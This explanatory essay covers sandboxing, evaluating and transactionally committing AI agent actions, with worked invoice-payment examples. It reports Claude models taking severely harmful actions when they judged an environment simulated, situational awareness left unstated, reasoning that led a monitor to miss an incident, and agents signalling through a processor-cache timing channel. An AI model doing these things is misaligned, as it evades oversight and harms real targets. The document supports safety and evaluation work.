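They also found that agents in separate environments could communicate through a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. One agent removed certain data from the cache, and another timed how long the data took to load. The second agent could reconstruct a message from the pattern of fast and slow loads. Such a channel would undermine voting even if no agent reached the internet. Three subagents that read an invoice in three sandboxes count as independent readers only if none can pass its answer to the others.

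Isolation also ends when people start to use the model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that once OpenAI's staff have access to a model, they can connect it to the wider internet, Slack and code repositories. At that stage, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. A developer therefore has to judge whether an agent is fit to leave the sandbox, based partly on what it did there.

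### When the agent suspects a test

That judgment is harder if the agent behaves differently because it thinks its surroundings are fake. Anthropic studied this by forking the incident transcripts, editing the evidence in them, and checking whether the models' actions changed.

Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

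The researchers also showed individual tool results from the Mythos 5 incident to fresh copies of the same model, without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. This favours the small, separate questions of amplification, because the model could read the evidence reasonably well when it was not partway through a task.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the figures to the real world. A model that attacks only what it correctly identifies as simulated would do no harm outside the simulation, but one that also called the real internet simulated could do a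 great deal of harm.

A simple model separates these possibilities. Suppose an agent causes harm with probability r when it believes its surroundings are real and t when it believes they are simulated. Let b be the chance that it believes the real world is real, and c the chance that it believes the copy is real. If nothing else affects its behaviour, then

harm in reality − harm in the copy = (b − c)(r − t).

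Suppose an agent causes harm in 30% of the runs it believes are simulated (t = 30%) and in none of the runs it believes are real (r = 0). If it recognizes 90% of the copies, it causes harm in 27% of test runs. If it mistakes the real world for a simulation 1% of the time, it causes harm in 0.3% of real runs. The test overstates the rate of harm by a factor of 90, but 100,000 real runs would still include about 300 harmful ones.

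Test recognition can also make a model look safer than it is. In 2025, models in simulated offices behaved more dangerously when they concluded that a situation was real, according to The Jerusalem Post. For such a model, r is larger than t. Because the error can go in either direction, developers can't correct for it by always adjusting their results in the same direction.

They also can't measure it just by counting the transcripts in which a model mentions a test. TechRadar reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's researchers found Claude Mythos Preview had situational awareness that it often didn't put into words. What a model does write may also be unreliable. Anthropic initially thought its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but it withdrew that view because it rested on the models' own statements. Mythos 5's written reasoning also led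 an automated monitor to treat the environment as simulated, so the monitor missed the incident.

Better prompts can remove one source of confusion. Anthropic now recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". If the sandbox leaks, the claim becomes false and gives the agent a reason to doubt everything else it sees, but the instruction still applies.

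### How far results can differ

Unfaithful tools and changed behaviour both alter the transcripts that an agent produces. A single number can therefore limit their combined effect. Let P be the distribution of transcripts in the copy and R the distribution in reality. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability of any event E:

d(P, R) = max over E of |P(E) − R(E)|.

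It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no transcript could come from both. Now give each transcript x a payoff u(x) between 0 and 1. The expected payoffs in the copy and in reality differ by at most that distance:

|E_P[u] − E_R[u]| ≤ d(P, R).

The expected payoff equals the average, over all thresholds between 0 and 1, of the probability that the payoff exceeds the threshold. Moving from the sandbox to reality changes each of those probabilities by at most d, so their average changes by at most d. If an agent earns 0.97 on average in the sandbox and d is 0.05, it will earn at least 0.92 on average in reality.

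The payoff has to mean the same thing in the sandbox as in real use. A transfer to a forger loses no money there, so the developer must score it as if the money were real. The transcript must also cover every consequence that counts, including a complaint that arrives a week later.

Small differences add up over a long task. Suppose that, as long as two runs have gone the same way so far, the next step differs in distribution by at most ε, counting both the agent's choice and the tool's reply. After n steps, the distance is at most

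1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 1% and 40 steps, this is 33%, and an average of 0.97 in the copy guarantees only 0.64 in reality.

The bound can also be needlessly pessimistic. If every simulated payment reference starts with "TEST", no transcript containing a reference could come from the real bank, and the distance may be close to 1 even if the agent ignores the prefix. When the payoff depends only on who received how much, the developer can compare only those facts. The prefix then matters only if it changes whom the agent pays or how much.

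Estimating the distance d requires some real transcripts. A developer can mix them with an equal number from the copy and train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The best possible classifier would be right with probability (1 + d)/2, so if a classifier is right 60% of the time on new transcripts, d is at least about 0.2. Accuracy no better than chance doesn't prove that d is small, because a better classifier, possibly the agent itself, might detect a difference that the first one missed.

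The distance also depends on the agent. Suppose the simulated bank has a flaw that lets a payment through without the manager's approval, and an untrained agent triggers it in 2% of runs. If training rewards completed payments, the agent may learn to use the flaw every time. An estimate of the distance made before training would then no longer apply, even though the copy hasn't changed.

Random audits avoid the problem of distance. Under counterfactual oversight, the agent can't predict which live cases a person will review, so those cases differ from the rest only by sampling error.

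This can make a small audit of live payments more informative than a very large sandbox test. If 10,000 sandbox runs contain no bad payment, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate in the sandbox is below about 0.03%. But if the distance could be as much as 5%, the real rate could be just over 5%. If an audit of 100 live payments finds no bad ones, the developer can be 95% confident that the real rate is below about 3%, but the audit can only happen after the money has been sent.

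### What the company can copy

In the invoice task, the company owns some of the systems and can copy those well. The rest of the world is much harder to put in a sandbox:

| Part of the task | What a sandbox can hold | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger | An exact branch of the database | Entries that colleagues make after the branch |
| Code repository, such as the company's payment scripts | An exact clone | Other people's clones and later changes |
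| Bank | Simulated balances and replies | Fraud checks, other customers and their reports |
| Supplier | A language model that writes plausible emails | What the supplier knows, remembers and decides |

The sandboxed ledger and repository meet every condition for re-running except the one about time. An agent can post the payment in a branch, find that it has chosen the wrong cost centre and start again. If it breaks a payment script, it can discard the clone. The developer has to keep real credentials out of the copy, or a working script could pay a real supplier.

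The bank's decisions depend partly on information from other customers. Suppose three businesses reported the account ending 0932 for fraud this morning. The real bank might freeze a transfer to that account, but a simulated bank would accept it unless its designer had included such a report. The company can't copy the reports into the simulation because the bank wouldn't share them. The company's own payment could also affect other customers. If it reports a loss, the bank may block the account before another business pays.

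A company can use a simulated supplier to give its agent practice in asking politely about new bank details, with the supplier playing an honest firm in one run and a forger in the next. But if the company doesn't know whether the real supplier has changed banks, it can't find out from the simulation, however many times the agent calls, because every answer comes from the scenario's author or the model's guess. Someone has to phone the real supplier, and that call can't be re-run from the same starting point because the supplier will remember it.

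The agent's work on the company's own systems is easier to keep. After a successful run, the branch contains a correct ledger entry and the clone contains a working script, but the supplier still hasn't received the $1,200. Colleagues may also have changed the real ledger in the meantime.

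## Transactional tools: staging, commit and compensation

A developer can move finished work from a copy into the real system with a transaction, the all-or-nothing group of changes that Gray analysed. Database engineers expect a transaction to have four properties, known as ACID. Atomicity means that either all the changes take effect or none do. Consistency means that the data still obey their rules afterwards, for example that debits equal credits. Isolation prevents simultaneous transactions from interfering with one another, and durability means that a committed change survives a crash.

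Atomicity and isolation matter most for re-running a node. Until a transaction commits, the database can discard the attempt completely, and no other transaction has used its unfinished results.

An ordinary transaction covers one database, but an agent's task may also involve files, shell commands and other companies' services.

### Holding back a whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software treat the entire task as one transaction. In its example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message for colleagues. Each tool call looks routine, but the message may reveal the key. A filter that searches for the key's exact text could miss it if the summary encoded or reworded it.

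They state the problem in terms of the information available to a safeguard. Let H be the full history of a task and π(H) the part visible to the safeguard. If H ends in a harmful effect, H′ ends in an acceptable one, and π(H) = π(H′), the safeguard can't reliably block the first effect and allow the second. For example, a filter that receives only outgoing messages has no information about where their contents came from.

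Cordon therefore sits between the agent and its tools and delays the decision until it can examine the task as a whole:

1. **Prepare.** The agent works as usual, but its file changes go into shadow state, a private version of the workspace. When the agent reads a file back, it sees its own edits, while everyone else still sees the original. Emails, payments and other outside effects go into an outbox. Each entry records the recipient, the content, the earlier results that contributed to it and an idempotency key.
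2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the file changes, the waiting effects and their origins together. It may ask a person to approve one particular action.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes into the real workspace and releases the approved effects. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels whatever is in the outbox.

The commit rule is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

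T is the transaction, E its outside effects, and W and D its local writes and deletions. Cₜ is the set of constraints at time t: what the user wants, what the agent has authority to do and what the policy permits. A task may commit only if it is valid under the current constraints, all its outside effects are still pending, and the system can still undo all its local changes. A payment that was valid at 10:00 can no longer commit if the user cancels the purchase at 10:20.

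Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which combined nine types of existing defence with five types of risk. Without protection, the agent committed the forbidden effect in all 45. Adapted versions of the existing defences stopped the effect before commit in 14 workflows, detected it afterwards in 5 and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it before commit in all 45. In one case, a routine-looking helper command added data to a sensitive login configuration, a change that was visible in shadow state but not in the tool request. In another, a clean-up command stayed within its permitted folder but deleted far too many files.

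The researchers built these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules describe, so the perfect score shows that the rules work as intended but doesn't show that they cover most of what could go wrong. The researchers also tested each existing defence by itself on its five cases, whereas a company could combine several. Cordon did not lower the agent's scores on ordinary tasks, which were 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on a customer-service benchmark, and 100% either way on a set of command-line tasks.

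Cordon's rollback was fast and complete for files. In 15 trials with five scripted failures, Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to roll back, left no differences in the file system, and passed all 15 checks that the task could resume. Two simple Git commands took 11 to 12 milliseconds, left a median of 73 differences and passed none of the checks. Adding a command that removes untracked files let Git pass 12 of the 15 checks. The other three failed because Git had not restored file permissions. Cordon does much of its work before anything fails, so the full cycle of failed step, rollback and check took a median of 179 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 111 for the Git methods.

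These figures apply only to recoverable local state, as does Chen and colleagues' guarantee of full rollback. Cordon can discard an email in the outbox, but after sending one it can only keep a record for an audit or a later correction. It also can't roll back changes made by a plugin it can't observe. The commit is all-or-nothing only for local changes. The bank and the email service act separately, so the payment may go through while the email fails. After a crash, Cordon doesn't resend an effect that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete.

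### What a restored branch has to remember

A transaction can only be rolled back to its start. Many agent systems also let an agent save a checkpoint, fork into branches, restore an earlier checkpoint and merge branches, even after some actions have committed. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for deciding whether such an operation is safe, and illustrates it with an agent buying one laptop for a school.

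The agent reserves the budget and saves a checkpoint. The school then approves one purchase, and the agent chooses supplier R and authorizes the payment. The agent then restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L and merges that branch into the current run. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment. If the software relies on that workspace, it may ask the school to approve the purchase again, or continue with L even though the agent has authorized payment to R.

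The method keeps a log of authorizations outside the agent's control, and restoring a checkpoint doesn't change it. Write r for the budget reservation, a for the approval, p for a payment and s for the shipment. The school's policy allows two complete sequences,

r a p_L s and r a p_R s,

and any beginning of either. When the restored branch reaches the approval step, the software finds that the school has already approved this purchase, so it reuses the existing authorization record. A second approval would break the one-purchase rule, and without any approval the branch couldn't continue. The reuse adds nothing to the log, which still reads r a p_R. If the branch then tried to pay L, the log would become r a p_R p_L, which is not the beginning of any allowed sequence. The branch has its old workspace back, but not its old choice of supplier.

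Saving every call and every authorization isn't enough to enforce this. Suppose the restored branch contains the call "approve purchase 42". The software must determine whether that call refers to an action the school has already authorized or to a new one. Zheng and colleagues prove that two records can contain the same calls, actions and authorizations but require opposite verdicts because those items are linked differently. A missing link can't be recovered from the wording of a call. In the invoice task, a key based on the payment's purpose can supply the link if every copy of the step keeps that key.

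To check a proposed change, the software lists all the ways the task could finish within the policy. It then removes any that would reach a point where a result the task still requires has become impossible. One removal can make another necessary, so it repeats this step until nothing changes. If no ways remain, it rejects the change and returns a proof that no safe version exists. Otherwise, it allows exactly the ways that remain, which form the largest safe set.

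A software release shows why checking each plan separately would fail. The normal plan obtains approval (y) and then deploys (x). The emergency plan deploys first and then files a report (z). The policy allows yx and xz but forbids xy. Suppose a workflow must keep both plans available. If it deploys first, the normal plan can finish only as xy, which is forbidden, so the checker removes xz. The emergency plan then has no permitted way to finish, so the checker also removes yx, leaving nothing. It therefore rejects the combined workflow, even though each plan is safe by itself.

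Zheng and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the core of the method. The Lean proofs show that the finite checker accepts a change exactly when a safe set of runs exists, and that the rules for editing workflows are correct for two forms each of fork, restore and merge. They also cover switching to the new rules in a single step, tool calls that overlap with the switch, and any finite sequence of later calls. Zheng and colleagues proved by hand, without Lean, that the links are necessary and that the complete runtime behaves like an ideal machine. On accepted test cases with 2 to 128 possible results, the checker took 0.11 to 53 milliseconds.

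The guarantee assumes that every tool call passes through the trusted software and that someone has correctly registered the possible calls and the policy. It also covers only whether a call is permitted. If R is a fraudulent supplier, the checker can prevent a second payment to L, but it would not block the first.

### Undoing effects after commit

When an effect has already left the system, the remaining option is compensation. The idea goes back to databases whose transactions lasted so long that they held up everyone else's work. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of smaller ones, each of which commits immediately. They called the series a saga. Each step Tᵢ has a compensating transaction Cᵢ. If step j fails, the system runs

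T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁.

A saga guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensation amends the ones that did. Compensation undoes a step's practical effect, such as by cancelling a reserved seat, but it need not return the database to its earlier state. A saga also gives up isolation, since other transactions can run between its steps and read the partial results.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted this design for teams of language-model agents. In their example, agents plan a trip and then book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the software cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight to Berlin, in that order, and the agents revise the plan. The software stores booking references, prices and cancellation deadlines outside the agents' conversations, so it can cancel a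 booking even if the agent that made it is no longer available.

The SagaLLM experiments tested planning more than compensation. They used four scheduling problems with no live bookings, and mostly reported sample schedules instead of success rates. One problem shows why an agent needs a fixed record of the past. Pat had reached the airport at 12:40 to collect two wedding guests, and at 1:00 an accident slowed traffic. DeepSeek R1's new schedule had Pat leave for the airport shortly after 1:00, as if the first trip had never happened. SagaLLM stores completed actions in a log that replanning can't change.

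Kang and colleagues included a simplified version of SagaLLM's compensation method in their customer-service tests. It raised the average reward in 7 of the 18 combinations of model and domain, helping four of the six models on airline tasks but only one in retail. They did not confirm that their version reproduced the original system, so these results are limited evidence about SagaLLM itself.

Exact undo has stronger experimental support. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a team of agents that repairs failing cloud services. Before each attempted repair, the software records the system's state and its severity, μ, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines. The agent then runs up to 20 commands. The repair commits if the system hasn't crashed and

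μ(after) ≤ μ(before).

If an attempt leaves the system worse than before, an undo agent reverses its commands, starting with the last. The software refuses any command it can't undo, or replaces it with one it can, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. The severity between attempts therefore never rises above its starting level.

The researchers compared three versions on 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o:

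| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |
| Try only one repair | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Try another repair without undoing the last | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |

The set of problems is small, but the difference between retrying with and without undo is large. Retrying without undo took longer and solved only one more problem than a single attempt, because each failed repair gave the next one a worse starting point. These results come from benchmarks. Other agents for cloud operations are in production use, but *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that every report of such use came from the operator that built the agent, and that none had been independently replicated.

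The guarantee depends on exact undo and on only one agent making changes at a time. It also doesn't cover what happens during a repair. In one of the paper's illustrations, severity rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9. The other agents see only 12 and 9, but a rollback won't restore a customer's order that failed when severity was 18.

Few agents can undo their actions yet. Ding and colleagues' survey of always-on agents classified 435 works and described rollback as the rarest capability. The works focused more on storing and retrieving state than on governing or recovering it. The survey also counts outside commitments as part of an agent's state, because each commitment must be traceable to whatever authorized it. Compensation needs that link too, because cancelling a booking requires identifying it first.

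### What compensation leaves behind

Compensation almost always leaves a residue, meaning some difference between the world before the action and the world after the attempt to undo it:

| Action | Compensation | Residue |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the supplier $1,200 | The supplier refunds it, less a $30 fee | The company is $30 poorer, and the supplier may have set goods aside |
| Email the supplier that the money is on its way | Send a correction | The supplier has read both messages and may have made promises based on the first |
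| Book the last seat on a flight | Cancel the booking | The company pays a fee, and another traveller may have bought a dearer ticket |

A company can often accept the residue of a single compensation. The residue becomes a problem when an orchestrator uses compensation to re-run a node. Suppose it makes ten payment attempts and has the supplier refund the first nine. The refunds cost $270 in fees, and the later attempts start under different conditions from the first. By the tenth, the supplier has received nine payments and nine refund requests, and may have stopped answering.

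The right compensation also depends on what others did in the meantime. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains that a compensating transaction must account for the original transaction and any others that depended on it. If the supplier shipped the goods when the money arrived, a refund alone would leave the company with free goods. Someone would also have to arrange their return, which the designer of a simple "refund" tool may not have foreseen.

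Compensation can also fail. If a saga has to reverse five steps, and each reversal independently has a 98% chance of success, all five will succeed about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). In the other 10% of cases, the task is only partly reversed, and a person has to deal with it.

### Outside replies divide the task

Before a transaction commits, the orchestrator can re-run the agent's work, as long as the software can intercept every change and the agent reads from saved copies. It can discard the shadow state, empty the outbox and start again from the same point. It can run ten versions and compare them, as it could in a plain sandbox, but it can also put the best one into effect by committing it.

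Staging works for a whole task only if the agent needs no response from the outside world before the task ends. An email held in the outbox can't get a reply, so if the next step depends on the supplier's answer, the software has to release the email, and the output commit problem arises in the middle of the task.

Suppose an invoice arrives with new bank details, and settling it takes 12 steps. The agent needs a reply from the supplier after step 4 and one from the bank after step 9:

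| Steps | Work | Why the stretch ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Read the invoice, check the ledger, compare the bank details with those on file, ask the supplier about the change | The agent needs the supplier's reply |
| 5–9 | Save the reply, update the supplier's record, choose a cost centre, draft the ledger entry, order the payment | The agent needs the bank's confirmation |
| 10–12 | Post the entry with the payment reference, file the invoice, email the supplier | The task is complete |

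The task has three re-runnable stretches instead of one. While working on step 8, the orchestrator can return to step 5 any number of times, because the supplier's reply is now a saved input. It can also generate a different version of the question in step 4, but that won't show how the supplier would have answered it. If the orchestrator finds at step 11 that it misread the invoice at step 1, it can roll back only to the start of step 10, after the money has gone.

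The division also reduces how much the orchestrator can explore. With two options at each step, it could try all 2¹² = 4,096 paths in a single stretch before choosing one. With three stretches, it can try 2⁴ = 16 paths and must commit to one, then 2⁵ = 32 from there, and finally 2³ = 8, for a total of 56. It never tries the other 15 openings with real replies. In general, replies needed at k different points within a task divide it into k + 1 stretches.

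A designer can sometimes remove a division. If the agent needs to ask the supplier about both the bank details and a missing delivery, one email can cover both. The agent can also ask at the start, when little work depends on the answer. Some services offer a provisional reply. For example, a hotel may hold a room until 6 p.m. and release it if nobody confirms. The agent then learns that the room is available without booking it, though nobody else can book it in the meantime.

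Databases have a stricter version of the hold, called two-phase commit. Every participant first guarantees that it can carry out its part, and a coordinator then tells them all to go ahead or to stop. Chang and Geng decided against it for agents because it needs more coordination and can leave participants stuck while the outcome is uncertain. A bank might agree to such a protocol, but a supplier who has read an emailed question can't undo that if the transaction aborts.

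### Waiting, conflicts and mistaken approval

Longer stretches before a commit give the orchestrator more freedom to retry, but they also delay the work. In Cordon's tests, approving every risky action raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. Rejecting them all lowered it to 23.6 seconds, because the agent stopped early. A finance manager may take until the next morning to respond, when the supplier's prompt-payment discount has expired and the email in the outbox gives yesterday's date.

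The world can also change before the staged effects are committed. Suppose colleagues make a conflicting change to the supplier's records once every ten working hours on average, at random times. If the task waits five minutes before committing, the chance of a conflict is about 0.8%. If it waits eight working hours, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55%.

STRATUS prevents conflicts between its own agents with a lock that lets only one of them make changes at a time. A company can't lock its ledger for a day while a manager considers one invoice, and a lock can't stop a supplier from changing banks. The alternative is to check again at the end. Zheng and colleagues' checker treats its verdict as out of date and repeats the check if another call has committed since it examined the record. The new check can find that a colleague has already paid the invoice, but only if the payment is in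 the record. If the check finds a conflict, the agent has to redo some of the work, and may have to do so several times on a busy ledger.

The final difficulty is that the validator can be wrong. On a second benchmark, for example, STRATUS solved half of 18 problems with GPT-4o, but in eight problems it relied on restarting the failing components. The benchmark's artificial faults disappeared after a restart, so the alerts cleared and the system looked healthy, but a restart would not have fixed a faulty setting or a broken machine.

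Free retries can make such errors more common. Suppose 20% of an agent's attempts are good, and the validator accepts every good attempt but also 5% of the bad ones. With a single attempt, the chance of committing a bad result is 0.8 × 0.05 = 4%. If the agent rolls back after each rejection and tries again until something passes, the chance rises to

0.04 / (0.20 + 0.04) ≈ 17%.

The chance of committing a good result also rises, from 20% to 83%. That is an excellent trade for a repair the company can still undo next week. For a payment to a new account, however, the company may prefer to limit retries, or to check whatever passes with a second validator that shares as few of the first one's blind spots as possible.
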